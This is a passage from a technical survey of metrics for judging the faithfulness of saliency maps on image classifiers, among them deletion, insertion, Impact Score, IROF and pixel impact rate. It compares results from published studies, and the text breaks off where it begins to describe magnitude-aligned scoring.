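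### An example with four segments

Take an image with four equal segments, A to D, and a map that ranks them in that order. To keep things simple, use the same replacement value for both metrics. Suppose the model gives these scores:

| Step | Visible during deletion | Score | Visible during insertion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 | none | 0.1 |
| 1 | B, C, D | 0.4 | A | 0.6 |
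| 2 | C, D | 0.2 | A, B | 0.8 |
| 3 | D | 0.1 | A, B, C | 0.9 |
| 4 | none | 0.1 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 |

By the trapezoid rule, the deletion score is

$$\frac{0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10}{4} = 0.30$$

and the insertion score is

$$\frac{0.35 + 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.90}{4} = 0.70$$

A map with the reverse ranking (D, C, B, A) would get 0.70 for deletion and 0.30 for insertion, both poor scores.

### Insertion is removal in the opposite order

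When both metrics use the same replacement value, insertion is equivalent to removing segments least important first (LIF). For example, after two insertion steps, A and B are visible. Removing the two least important segments, D and C, from the intact image also leaves A and B. In general, restoring the top *k* of *n* segments gives the same image as removing the bottom *n* − *k*. LIF removal therefore produces the insertion images in reverse order, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the area is again 0.70.

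The deletion score comes from removing segments most important first (MIF), so it generally uses different images. In the example, the two curves share only the intact image and the empty one.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that the insertion area equals 1 minus the deletion area if the replacement value is the same. This identity does not hold for the deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues, because the paper's deletion formula describes least-important-first (LIF) removal. It keeps the top-ranked pixels until last and measures how far the output has moved from the original.

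In the four-segment example, each segment contributes a fixed amount regardless of which others are visible (0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.1 for C and 0 for D). For any model like this, the insertion and deletion scores add up to the intact score plus the empty score, so the second metric adds no information. The sum is 1 here only because the intact score is 0.9 and the empty score is 0.1.

Computing both scores adds information when segments interact. The earlier classifier gives "car" a score of 0.9 if at least one of two wheels is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and ignores the sky. One map ranks both wheels above the sky, while another ranks the sky between the wheels. Both get an insertion score of about 0.77, because the first wheel is enough to raise the classifier's score to 0.9. Their deletion scores are 0.50 and 0.77, because the classifier's score falls only once both wheels are gone. If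 the classifier needed both wheels, only insertion would separate the maps.

The original insertion and deletion metrics differ in both removal order and replacement value. Insertion is LIF removal with a blur, and deletion is MIF removal with a constant colour. When a saliency map does well on one and badly on the other, either difference could be responsible.

### Insertion minus deletion

Since a good map should do well on both metrics, Englebert and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. In the four-segment example, this gives 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

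If insertion and deletion use the same replacement value, a random ranking has an average combined score of zero. With a random order, the *k* segments visible at any point in either process are a random set of *k*, so the two areas are equal on average. This no longer holds when insertion uses a blur and deletion a constant colour. With one replacement value, the combined score is also in effect the Symmetric Relevance Gain that Pihlgren and Främling used.

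Subtraction also hides how a method reached its total. On ResNet50, Englebert and colleagues report these scores for three methods:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

(They calculated the last column before rounding.) Integrated Gradients is a gradient-based method that averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the original. Its combined score is almost the same as Grad-CAM's, but it has by far the best deletion score and the worst insertion score of the three. Englebert and colleagues infer that gradient methods find pixels whose removal disrupts the prediction but which are not enough to produce it. It is better to report all three numbers, because the combined score alone does not show this difference.

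### RISE's scores in 2018 and since

Petsiuk and colleagues tested four methods on the validation images of ImageNet, and explained whichever class the model found most probable:

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
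| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

RISE came first in every column. Its lead in insertion is fairly clear, but its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 is only 0.0034, and RISE's score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. LIME also used far fewer samples.

Petsiuk and colleagues say that the values are better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier, but this is true only of insertion. All four methods have better deletion scores on VGG16. A model that is more confident throughout has higher insertion and deletion curves, which improves its insertion score but worsens its deletion score, so scores from different models are weak evidence of whose maps are more faithful.

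Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. RISE's deletion score on ResNet50 is 0.11 in Petsiuk and colleagues' 2018 table and 0.28 in Englebert and colleagues' table. The main cause is probably that Englebert and colleagues blurred removed pixels in deletion as well as insertion, though they also used a sample of 2,000 images and 6,000 masks instead of 8,000. Grad-CAM's score rose similarly, from 0.12 to 0.31, even though it uses no masks.

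A fair comparison therefore needs the same models, images and settings for every method. Møller and colleagues ran one on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a constant for deletion and a blur for insertion as in 2018. Two of their models were ResNet50 and VGG16. The others were ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. The figures are insertion minus deletion:

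| Model | RISE | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | Ra-NEM | Rank of RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.313 | 0.395 | 1st of 9 |
| ResNet50 | 0.568 | 0.484 | 0.397 | 0.607 | 2nd of 9 |
| ViT | 0.336 | 0.254 | 0.456 | 0.506 | 6th of 8 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.253 | 0.321 | 0.332 | 0.468 | 7th of 9 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. Møller and colleagues proposed Ra-NEM and trained it on the insertion and deletion curves, so its high scores are not independent evidence that it is faithful.

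RISE still performs well on the two networks from the 2018 paper. On the two newer models, it falls behind Integrated Gradients, which it beat easily on the older ones. Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's smooth masks favour compact regions, which suits the older convolutional networks but not models that divide the image into patches. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

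RISE's rank varies even between studies of vision transformers. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) introduces another class-activation method, ADAPT-CAM, and tests it on 500 ImageNet images. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, RISE was the strongest of the existing methods, with 0.734 for insertion and 0.484 for deletion, compared with 0.754 and 0.352 for ADAPT-CAM. RISE therefore came second in this study but sixth in the other, which used different competitors and settings. The 2018 table is good evidence about four methods on two networks, but not about how RISE ranks in general.

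### What a report of the scores has to state

The first choice to make is the replacement value, because it can change the ranking of methods as well as their scores. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 methods on ResNet50 and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on this value. *Learn to Rank* (2026) addresses this by reporting results for black, mean-colour and blurred replacements.

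The target score can be a probability or a logit. Petsiuk and colleagues used probabilities, while Picard and colleagues describe the metrics with logits. Suppose there are two classes and the predicted class leads by 10 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.99995. If removing a region lowers the predicted class's logit by 4, its probability only falls to about 0.998, so the curve barely moves even though much of the evidence is gone. Removing a region can also raise another class's logit, which lowers the predicted class's probability even if its own logit stays the same. Logits avoid both problems, but they have no fixed scale, so an area of 3.2 on one network can't be compared with 3.2 on another.

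The step size and the rule for computing the area affect the score most when there are few steps. The insertion score in the four-segment example is 0.70 by the trapezoid rule, 0.66 as a plain average of all five scores (as in the AOPC), and 0.80 by the formula of Møller and colleagues, which leaves out the starting point. With 224 steps, these differences become negligible. But the step size also changes the images the model receives, since removing single pixels leaves scattered holes and removing 9 × 9 blocks leaves solid ones.

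Researchers also differ in how much of the image they remove. Samek and colleagues stopped at 15.7%, while Petsiuk and colleagues continue to 100%. The rankings A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C tie if removal stops at half the image, but if it continues to the end, the first gets a deletion score of 0.30 and the second 0.325. Stopping early concentrates the test on the top of the ranking, which is what most people look at in a map. Full removal tests the whole ranking, but much of the area under the curve then comes from images with little left in them.

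Raw areas depend on how confident the model was to begin with. If every score in the four-segment example were half as large, the deletion score would be 0.15 instead of 0.30, although the map would be no better. Normalising fixes this by rescaling each curve so that the intact image scores 1 and the fully altered image scores 0. Fong and Vedaldi rescaled their scores in a similar way, with the fully blurred image as the lower reference point. The example's normalised deletion score is

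$$\frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.25$$

and halving all the scores leaves it unchanged. Normalising breaks down when the intact and fully altered images have nearly the same score, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Deletion and insertion need a rule for tied pixels, as the pointing game does. Software that processes ties in storage order removes a superpixel's pixels row by row. Removing them together or in random order avoids this artefact. The problem is worst for methods that only pick out a set of important pixels. Møller and colleagues include two such methods in their comparison and acknowledge that they may be at a disadvantage because they do not rank individual pixels.

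Some saliency maps, including LRP's, use negative values for evidence against the class. Researchers should report whether they rank pixels by signed value, which leaves this evidence until last, or by absolute value, which can put it first. Fong and Vedaldi found such evidence in a photograph of a truck, where blurring a box around the back bumper raised the "truck" score from 0.717 to 0.850. Ranking the bumper high by absolute value would correctly reflect its influence on the output, but removing it early would make the deletion score worse.

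Finally, a report needs a random-order control like the one Samek and colleagues used. In the four-segment example, random orders average 0.50 on both metrics, so a deletion score of 0.30 is clearly better than chance. The 2018 table has no random-order row, so we can't tell how much of Grad-CAM's deletion score of 0.1232 comes from a good ranking and how much from ResNet50's confidence falling regardless of which pixels are removed first.

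## Does removing the highest-impact segment change the model's decision?

Removing the highest-impact segment often does not change the model's decision. In *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019) hid the regions that four explanation methods marked as critical, and ResNet-50's predicted class changed in only 35% to 51% of images, depending on the method. Such tests treat a segment or marked region as a single unit, so their results are easier to interpret than the area under an insertion or deletion curve. But a segment can matter to the model even if hiding it changes nothing, and hiding a large segment can change a lot merely because of its size.

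These tests have many names, including occlusion, ablation, exclusion and impact analysis. No established metric seems to be called "highest-impact segment", so anyone who uses the term has to say what they measured.

### Two meanings of "highest-impact"

"Highest-impact segment" can mean the segment the saliency map ranks first or the one whose removal changes the target score most. A test can therefore check whether hiding the map's top segment affects the model's output, or whether hiding another segment would affect it more.

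Suppose hiding each of four segments in turn lowers the target score by 0.40, 0.35, 0.05 and 0. A saliency map that ranks the 0.35 segment first identifies an important segment, but not the most important one. On another image, the drops might be 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0, so even a map that ranks the right segment first would show almost no impact. It helps to report both the drop for the map's top segment and the ratio of that drop to the largest one. These would be 0.35 and 0.875 for the first image, and 0.02 and 1 for the second.

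Measuring the drop for one segment takes two runs of the model, while finding the largest drop on a 7 × 7 grid takes 50.

If the test uses the same segments and replacement value, single-segment occlusion always finds the largest drop, because it ranks segments by that drop. Its perfect result is therefore not evidence that it explains the model well, though it does show the maximum other methods could reach. The rest of its ranking can still be poor, as its low score in the comparison by Pihlgren and Främling showed.

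The answer also depends on how the image is divided into segments. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) warns that the effect of removing features depends strongly on how many are removed together. Hiding a dog's face may overturn the prediction if the face is one segment, but if it is spread over four, hiding any one of them may have little effect, and the highest-impact segment may be elsewhere in the image.

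### The Impact Score

Lin and colleagues take the region that an explanation marks as critical, remove it and run the model again. The removal counts as having an impact if the predicted class changes, or if the model loses at least half of its confidence in the original class. The Impact Score is the share of images where this happens:

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i' \neq y_i \ \text{ or } \ z_i' \leq 0.5\, z_i\,\right]$$

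Here $y_i$ is the predicted class for image *i*, $z_i$ is the confidence in it, and the primes mark the values after removal. A stricter version counts only changes in the predicted class.

The experiment used 410 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. The last column below shows the share of images where confidence at least halved but the predicted class stayed the same, which is the difference between the two scores.

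| Method | Impact Score | Strict version | Confidence halved, same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.05% | 35.12% | 2.93% |
| SHAP | 44.15% | 40.24% | 3.91% |
| Expected Gradients | 51.22% | 47.80% | 3.42% |
| GSInquire | 76.10% | 50.73% | 25.37% |

Expected Gradients is a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images instead of using a single blank one. GSInquire, which two of the paper's authors had helped develop, leads Expected Gradients by 25 points, but nearly all of that lead comes from images where the class stayed the same. Counting only changes of class, the lead is 2.93 points, or 12 images out of 410, which could well be chance.

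Both conditions depend on things other than the map. The halving condition has a sharp cutoff, so a fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.45 counts but a fall to 0.46 does not. The class-change condition depends on how close the runner-up was. A model that gives "husky" 0.40 and "malamute" 0.38 will switch after a tiny loss of evidence, while one that gives "husky" 0.99 can lose much more without switching. With only two classes, the halving condition is redundant, because a halved confidence is at most 0.5 and the other class's confidence is then at least as high.

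The larger problem is that Lin and colleagues do not report how big the marked regions were or what replaced them. Hiding the entire image would score close to 100%, so a method can raise its Impact Score just by marking more of the image. The experiment had no control with random regions of the same size, which would have shown how much of each score came from size alone. In one of their examples, hiding the region that SHAP marked made the model more confident in its original class, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the region was critical.

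### Adversarial patches

Lin and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew what the model had relied on. They used adversarial patches, which are small patterns that make a classifier predict a class the attacker chose, almost regardless of the rest of the picture. They pasted patches of five sizes onto the same photographs, at random positions and angles, and kept the images where the prediction switched to the attacker's class. Because they placed the patches themselves, nobody had to annotate the images.

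Impact Coverage is the average intersection over union between the marked region and the patch. Across the five patch sizes, the results were:

| Method | Impact Coverage | Impact Score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4–1.5% | 8.8–10.8% |
| SHAP | 2.9–3.5% | 36.6–43.6% |
| Expected Gradients | 1.8–2.6% | 35.4–43.2% |
| GSInquire | 13.9–20.0% | 65.8–69.7% |

(In the published table the strict score is usually slightly higher than the ordinary one, which the definitions rule out. The columns are probably in the wrong order, so the figures here are the higher ones. The two never differ by more than 1.3 points.)

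A map can locate the patch and still have low coverage. A region that lies wholly inside the patch but fills only a fifth of it gets 20%, the same as GSInquire's best result, and so does a region five times the patch's size that contains all of it. LIME's result is easier to interpret because both of its numbers are low. Its regions barely overlapped the patch, and the attack still worked about nine times in ten when they were hidden. This is good evidence that LIME, with the settings used here, did not find what was driving the prediction. It is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, where the features that drive a prediction rarely sit in one small square.

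### Necessary and sufficient segments

Hiding a segment can have no effect because the segment is irrelevant, or because the rest of the image contains enough evidence for the same prediction. For the earlier classifier that needs only one of a car's two wheels, hiding the left wheel leaves the score at 0.9. Hiding everything except the left wheel also leaves the score at 0.9, so that wheel alone is enough for the prediction. If a saliency map marks the left wheel, the Impact Score would still count the map as a failure.

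These are two separate properties. A region *S* is necessary to the extent that hiding it lowers the target score, which is the effect $\Delta_S$ from before. It is sufficient to the extent that showing it alone raises the score above that of an emptied image:

$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = f_c(x_S) - f_c(x_\emptyset)$$

where $x_S$ is the image with only *S* visible and $x_\emptyset$ is the image with everything hidden. For a single wheel, three simple classifiers give three different patterns:

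| The score is 0.9 if the image shows | Necessity of one wheel | Sufficiency of one wheel |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of two wheels | 0 | 0.8 |
| both of two wheels | 0.8 | 0 |
| at least two of a tricycle's three wheels | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a classifier uses only the wheels to recognize a tricycle, giving a score of 0.9 when at least two of the three are visible and 0.1 otherwise. Hiding one wheel leaves the score at 0.9, and showing only one leaves it at 0.1, so testing one wheel at a time doesn't reveal that the wheels matter. RISE does reveal this because it hides regions in combination. If each region is independently visible half the time, the score averages 0.7 over the images in which a given wheel is visible, compared with 0.5 for a background region.

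Real photographs seem to contain a good deal of this. Pihlgren and Främling also built maps by showing one region at a time and hiding the others, which ranks regions by sufficiency. These maps scored 14.9, slightly better than the 13.3 for hiding one region at a time but far below RISE's rule with thousands of random combinations. However, both one-region schemes need at most 50 runs of the model, and RISE's rule did only slightly better with that few runs.

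*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) removes the least relevant parts first to handle redundant evidence better, on the reasoning that a good map should preserve the model's performance for as long as possible. But as the insertion example showed, this order cannot reveal whether a map ranks the car's second wheel above or below the sky.

### Showing only the marked region

Average Drop and Increase in Confidence are the most familiar tests of sufficiency, and both came into use with Grad-CAM++ in 2018. One rescales the saliency map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that the important pixels stay as they were and the rest fade out. If $Y_i$ is the target score for the intact image and $O_i$ is the score for the faded one, then

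$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

$$\text{Increase in Confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[O_i > Y_i\right]$$

If the scores of three images go from 0.8 to 0.6, from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.9 to 0.45, the relative drops are 25%, 0% and 50%, so the Average Drop is 25%. The score rises for one of the three images, so the Increase in Confidence is 33%.

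A small Average Drop is good, because the experimenter has kept the important region and removed everything else. This is the opposite of the Impact Score, where the experimenter removes the important region and a large drop is good. Confidence can also rise if the faded background held evidence for another class.

A map that gives every pixel the value 1 leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect Average Drop of 0. The same map gets no credit under Increase in Confidence, because the model's score cannot rise when the image is unchanged, but this metric doesn't measure how large a rise is.

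*Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses a test that accounts for the size of the region. It finds the smallest rectangle that contains the most salient regions, crops the image to it and records the class probability for the crop. The resulting score measures how concentrated the information is, and lower values are better. LILI, a variant of LIME, performed best on most summary statistics when its masks were widened by 3 pixels. Cropping avoids painting over parts of the image, but if two salient regions are in opposite corners, the rectangle covers nearly the whole image.

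### Ranking segments by both effects

*Towards Explainable Image Classification* (Hasić, 2025) describes Any Segment Explanation (ASE), a method that scores each image segment by adding its sufficiency and necessity. ASE divides the image with two versions of the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts, and treats the uncovered area as one more segment. It measures sufficiency as the gain from inserting a segment into an empty baseline image, and necessity as the drop from deleting that segment from the intact image. The segment with the highest sum is the explanation.

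This works for both of the two-wheeled cars. Each wheel gets 0.8 in total, from sufficiency for one car and necessity for the other, and the sky gets 0. It fails for the tricycle because both terms are 0 for every wheel.

Hasić compared ASE with seven other methods on 10,000 ImageNet images. The closest competitor is Explain Any Concept (EAC), which also uses segments from Segment Anything but estimates Shapley values using a simplified copy of the model.

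| Model | ASE insertion | EAC insertion | ASE deletion | EAC deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.10 | 83.40 | 8.99 | 23.80 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 90.67 | 74.65 | 6.61 | 6.00 |
| ViT-b16 | 89.86 | 89.59 | 6.24 | 17.30 |
| ResNet-18 | 78.03 | 73.56 | 2.57 | 6.60 |

EAC has a better deletion score than ASE on MobileNet-v2, so ASE does not consistently outperform the alternatives, contrary to the summary. ASE is faster, taking 1.6 seconds per image compared with 60 for EAC. It scores well partly because it selects segments by the effect of inserting and deleting them, which is also what the insertion and deletion metrics measure. Single-segment occlusion has a stronger advantage of the same kind when the test is to find the largest drop.

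### Removing several segments

Top-*k* ablation is a simple way to account for other segments that can support the same decision when the top one is hidden. The evaluator hides the map's *k* highest-ranked segments together, records the drop in the target score or, over many images, the Impact Score, and repeats this for several values of *k*.

The choice of *k* can decide the result. Of the two earlier maps of the car, one ranks the sky last and the other ranks it between the wheels. They tie at *k* = 1, where neither shows any impact, and at *k* = 3, where every segment has been removed. Only *k* = 2 separates them, so it is safer to report results for a range of *k*.

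Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, did this with credit applications instead of images. Each application has 23 features, and they computed the Impact Score after removing the top *k*, for *k* from 1 to 10. They stopped at 10 because they did not expect any model to work reliably with more than half its inputs missing. Averaged over ten runs, their version of LIME scored higher than the official one for every *k*. All the methods in this comparison remove the same number of features, so a method cannot score higher by marking more of them, as it could in the experiment of Lin and colleagues.

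The value of *k* can also vary from image to image. A minimal deletion set is the smallest set of segments whose removal changes the model's decision. For the two-wheeled car, it is both wheels, and for the tricycle, it is any two of its three wheels. Finding it with certainty requires testing every segment, then every pair, then every triple, and so on. A 7 × 7 grid has 49 segments, 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game avoids this by searching for a smooth mask.

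Scoring a map doesn't require a search for the smallest set of segments whose removal changes the decision. The evaluator removes segments in the map's order until the decision changes, and the score is the number removed. The map of the car that keeps the wheels together needs 2 removals and the other map needs 3, so the first scores better. The count can never be lower than the size of the smallest set, which makes it a fair test of ranking, but it doesn't measure how the map orders the remaining segments.

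### IROF

IROF (Iterative Removal of Features) continues the removal to the end and takes an area, like the deletion score, but works with superpixels. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, argue that single pixels are the wrong unit for photographs, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and losing one of them should not change the output. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the image into segments with SLIC. They used 300.
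2. Give each segment the mean importance of its pixels.
3. Replace the segments with the dataset's mean colour, most important first, and record the class score after each replacement.
4. Divide all the scores by the score of the intact image.
5. Take the area over the curve and average it over many images.

As a formula, with $x_n^{(l)}$ for image *n* after *l* removals,

$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{AOC}\left(\frac{f_c(x_n^{(l)})}{f_c(x_n^{(0)})}\right)_{l=0}^{L}$$

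Higher scores are better. The metric is close to the AOPC of Samek and colleagues, but it uses superpixels instead of square blocks and corrects for the model's initial confidence.

Rieger and Hansen checked the metric itself, which few papers do. They reasoned that a good metric should be able to tell a real saliency map from a random ranking with only a few images. They removed the top 10% of segments, or the same number of pixels, and used a paired t-test to compare the damage with that from random removal. For plain gradient maps and 40 images, they found:

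| Metric | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| IROF, mean colour | 5.44 | 0.000004 |
| Square blocks (Samek and colleagues) | 2.77 | 0.009 |
| Single pixels, mean colour | 2.10 | 0.043 |
| Single pixels, black | 1.92 | 0.062 |
| IROF, black | 1.58 | 0.122 |

Two of the p-values are not below 0.05, although the text says they all are. IROF is the best of the five when it replaces segments with the mean colour and the worst when it replaces them with black, so superpixels alone do not explain its advantage. With Grad-CAM maps and 50 images, both versions of IROF beat all the alternatives. Blacking out Grad-CAM's top pixels one by one did slightly less damage than blacking out random ones, but the difference was not significant.

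The test shows that IROF is sensitive, but not that its rankings are right. A metric that only measured how well maps mark the edges of objects would also separate most maps from random rankings. Rieger and Hansen included a control for this, a Sobel edge detector, which does not use the model. On ResNet50, a random ranking scored 65.5, the edge detector 75.6, Integrated Gradients 76.2 and Grad-CAM 78.5. The edge detector thus gained 10 of the 13 points that separate Grad-CAM from chance. On a classifier of skin diseases, it scored 30.3 and beat plain gradients (25.7), Integrated Gradients (29.2) and LIME (23.2). Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, reached about 35.

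Rieger and Hansen also propose using IROF to compare networks. Less accurate networks had higher scores, which they take as a sign of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But the raw scores probably reflect how quickly each network fails as an image deteriorates, regardless of the saliency map. With Grad-CAM, VGG19 has the highest score of the five networks (86.1) and Xception the lowest (73.5), but in their random control VGG19 scores 68.4 and Xception only 50.1. Subtracting the random scores puts Xception ahead, 23.4 to 17.7.

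IROF takes little compute. With 300 segments, evaluating one map takes 301 runs of the model, so 100 images need about 30,000. Rieger and Hansen compare this with ROAR, a metric that retrains the network on images without their most important pixels. They estimate that running ROAR on all the methods in their study would take 241 days on eight GPUs.

### Correcting for the size of the region

Area matters most when each method decides for itself how much to mark. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Reasoning with trees*, propose the Pixel Impact Rate (PIR), which divides the drop in the class output by the number of hidden pixels:

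$$\text{PIR}(S) = \frac{f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus S})}{|S|}$$

Results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, show why a correction for region size is useful. Hiding the region that Grad-CAM marked changed ResNet18's predicted class in 47% of images, the highest share among twelve methods, but in most cases Grad-CAM had marked almost the whole picture. Its PIR was the lowest of the twelve.

Dividing by area can overcorrect, however. These are results for VGG-16 on 512 photographs of cats and dogs, where the last two rows are versions of the paper's own method, xAiTrees, which tests regions at several scales:

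| Method | Class changes when region is hidden | Class changes when only region is visible | PIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5% | 47% | 0.00460 |
| Grad-CAM | 7% | 51% | 0.00112 |
| LIME | 7% | 16% | 0.00090 |
| TreeB-Occ | 51% | 11% | 0.00023 |
| BP-TreeB-Occ | 63% | 4% | 0.00086 |

Occlusion has by far the best PIR in the table, but hiding its regions almost never changes the decision, and showing them alone preserves the decision only about half the time, which is roughly chance level with two classes. TreeB-Occ finds regions that are much closer to being both necessary and sufficient, yet its PIR is a twentieth of Occlusion's. The PIR favours small regions because the most influential pixels usually come first. A region of 100 pixels that lowers the score by 0.05 has a PIR of 0.0005, while a region of 2,000 pixels that lowers it by 0.80 has a PIR of 0.0004. The first region therefore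 ranks higher, although most people would prefer the second as an explanation.

The averages are also unstable because a tiny region can produce a very large ratio. Another version of xAiTrees has the highest mean PIR in this experiment, 0.00523, but its standard deviation across images is 0.0359. With 512 images, the standard error is about 0.0016, more than twice the lead over Occlusion.

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar correction with its Compact Activation Score, which is highest for maps that cover a small area but strongly influence the predicted class. This score also requires deciding how much impact a given reduction in area is worth. Reporting area and impact separately, or requiring every method to mark an area of the same size, avoids that decision.

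### When superpixels do worse than random

In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) picked out the most important superpixel, then took a region of the same size from the most salient part of each competing map. They hid the region and recorded how much the logit of the predicted class fell. In a separate test, they showed only the region and recorded the logit. They used 500 images from ImageNet and 500 from CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

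They ran both tests because a test that shows the segment alone might favour their own superpixel method, which picks the segment that produces the highest logit when shown alone.

Superpixels did best when the model saw only the marked region, especially when the segments were small. But when the region was hidden on ImageNet, all methods did poorly, and the superpixel methods, including LIME, did worse than random regions of the same size. (The caption to the results contradicts the text and says that all methods beat random regions.) Kenny and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs contain many objects that help with classification, so losing a small region has little effect. That would explain why all the methods did poorly, but not why superpixels did worse than random regions.

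For that they offer another explanation. A superpixel follows the edges of the object, so painting over it leaves a hole in the shape of the thing that was there, and the model can still recognise the outline. The other maps, and the random regions, have smoother shapes that cut across objects and distort them more. In support, they point out that the effect appeared with every superpixel method and disappeared when the model saw only the marked region. They did not test it directly. (The shape of a hole can also mislead a model in the opposite direction, by suggesting an object that was never there, which is part of what researchers call missingness bias.)

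The random regions in this experiment were not superpixels, so they differed from the selected segments in shape as well as location. A fairer control would hide randomly chosen superpixels, as the random ranking in the IROF experiments does. Every method beat that ranking on all five networks, though LIME only barely did so on ResNet50 (66.7 against 65.5). IROF removes all the segments in sequence instead of one, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, the result fits the explanation that superpixels scored below chance because of the shape of the holes, not because the segments were badly chosen.

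## What do the deletion and insertion scores ignore?

Deletion and insertion scores ignore how much importance a saliency map gives each pixel, because the two algorithms use the map only to decide which pixels to remove or restore next. Two maps that rank the pixels in the same order get the same scores, even if their importance values are very different. The scores also ignore how much information each pixel carries and how the model scores classes other than the one being explained. Researchers have proposed other metrics to address each of these omissions.

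### Three maps with the same scores

Take an image with three pixels. The target score is 0.9 for the intact image and 0.1 for the empty one, and removing the pixels lowers it by 0.6, 0.2 and 0 respectively, whatever else is visible. Here are three saliency maps for it:

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
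| Flat | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Peaked | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The exact map gives each pixel its true effect. The flat map makes all three pixels look about equally important, although the third does nothing. The second pixel accounts for a quarter of the total effect but looks unimportant in the peaked map. All three maps still rank the pixels in the same order, so the model receives the same images and produces the same curves.

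Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, showed on a real map that the deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. They took a map of a bird photograph from Score-CAM, a class-activation method, multiplied its values by a constant and applied a softmax. Larger constants concentrate the map on a smaller spot but never change the order of the pixels. The four resulting maps differed visibly in focus but had identical deletion and insertion scores.

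Using only the order does allow comparisons between methods with different scales. RISE's values are average probabilities and a gradient map's are slopes, so we can compare their rankings but not their sizes.

### Sparsity and correlation

To complement the two scores, Gomez and colleagues proposed three metrics that use the values. The first is sparsity. One rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, giving *S′*, and takes

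$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{S'_{\text{mean}}}$$

A high sparsity means that the map focuses on a small area. Sparsity is computed without the model, so a map with one bright pixel in a random place gets the highest possible value. Gomez and colleagues accept this because they intend sparsity only as a supplement. The rescaling also hides part of what is wrong with the flat map, which becomes (1, 0.5, 0), with a sparsity of 2.00, close to the exact map's 2.25.

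The other two metrics are Deletion Correlation and Insertion Correlation. They use the same altered images as the original scores, but instead of taking the area under the curve, they correlate the change in the class score at each step with the saliency of the pixels removed or restored. They are meant to measure calibration, where a perfectly calibrated map is one in which a pixel with twice the saliency of another has twice the effect on the class score.

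A linear correlation is more lenient than this definition, because adding a constant to every pixel changes the ratios but not the correlation. The flat map has a correlation of 0.98. When evidence is redundant, the correlation can instead be too low. The earlier car classifier needs only one of two wheels, and a sensible map might give both wheels 1 and the sky 0. Removing the first wheel changes nothing and removing the second lowers the classifier's score by 0.8, so the correlation is only 0.5.

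On the CUB-200 bird photographs, RISE had a Deletion Correlation of 0.57 with ResNet50, while Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM had correlations between 0.32 and 0.36. RISE ranked fourth of these five by deletion score, so the correlation adds information. Insertion Correlation was close to zero for every method and network tested, from −0.12 to 0.04. Gomez and colleagues attribute the low values to the fact that nobody had designed methods for calibration. Another possible reason is that the model's score stays low until enough of the bird is visible, so the largest rise comes after the most salient pixels have been inserted.

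*Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification* (2022) has since used both correlations alongside the two areas.

### Magnitude-aligned scoring

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, keep the insertion and deletion curves but add a penalty based on the map's values. Their metric is called magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS). At each step *k* of insertion, it compares two quantities:

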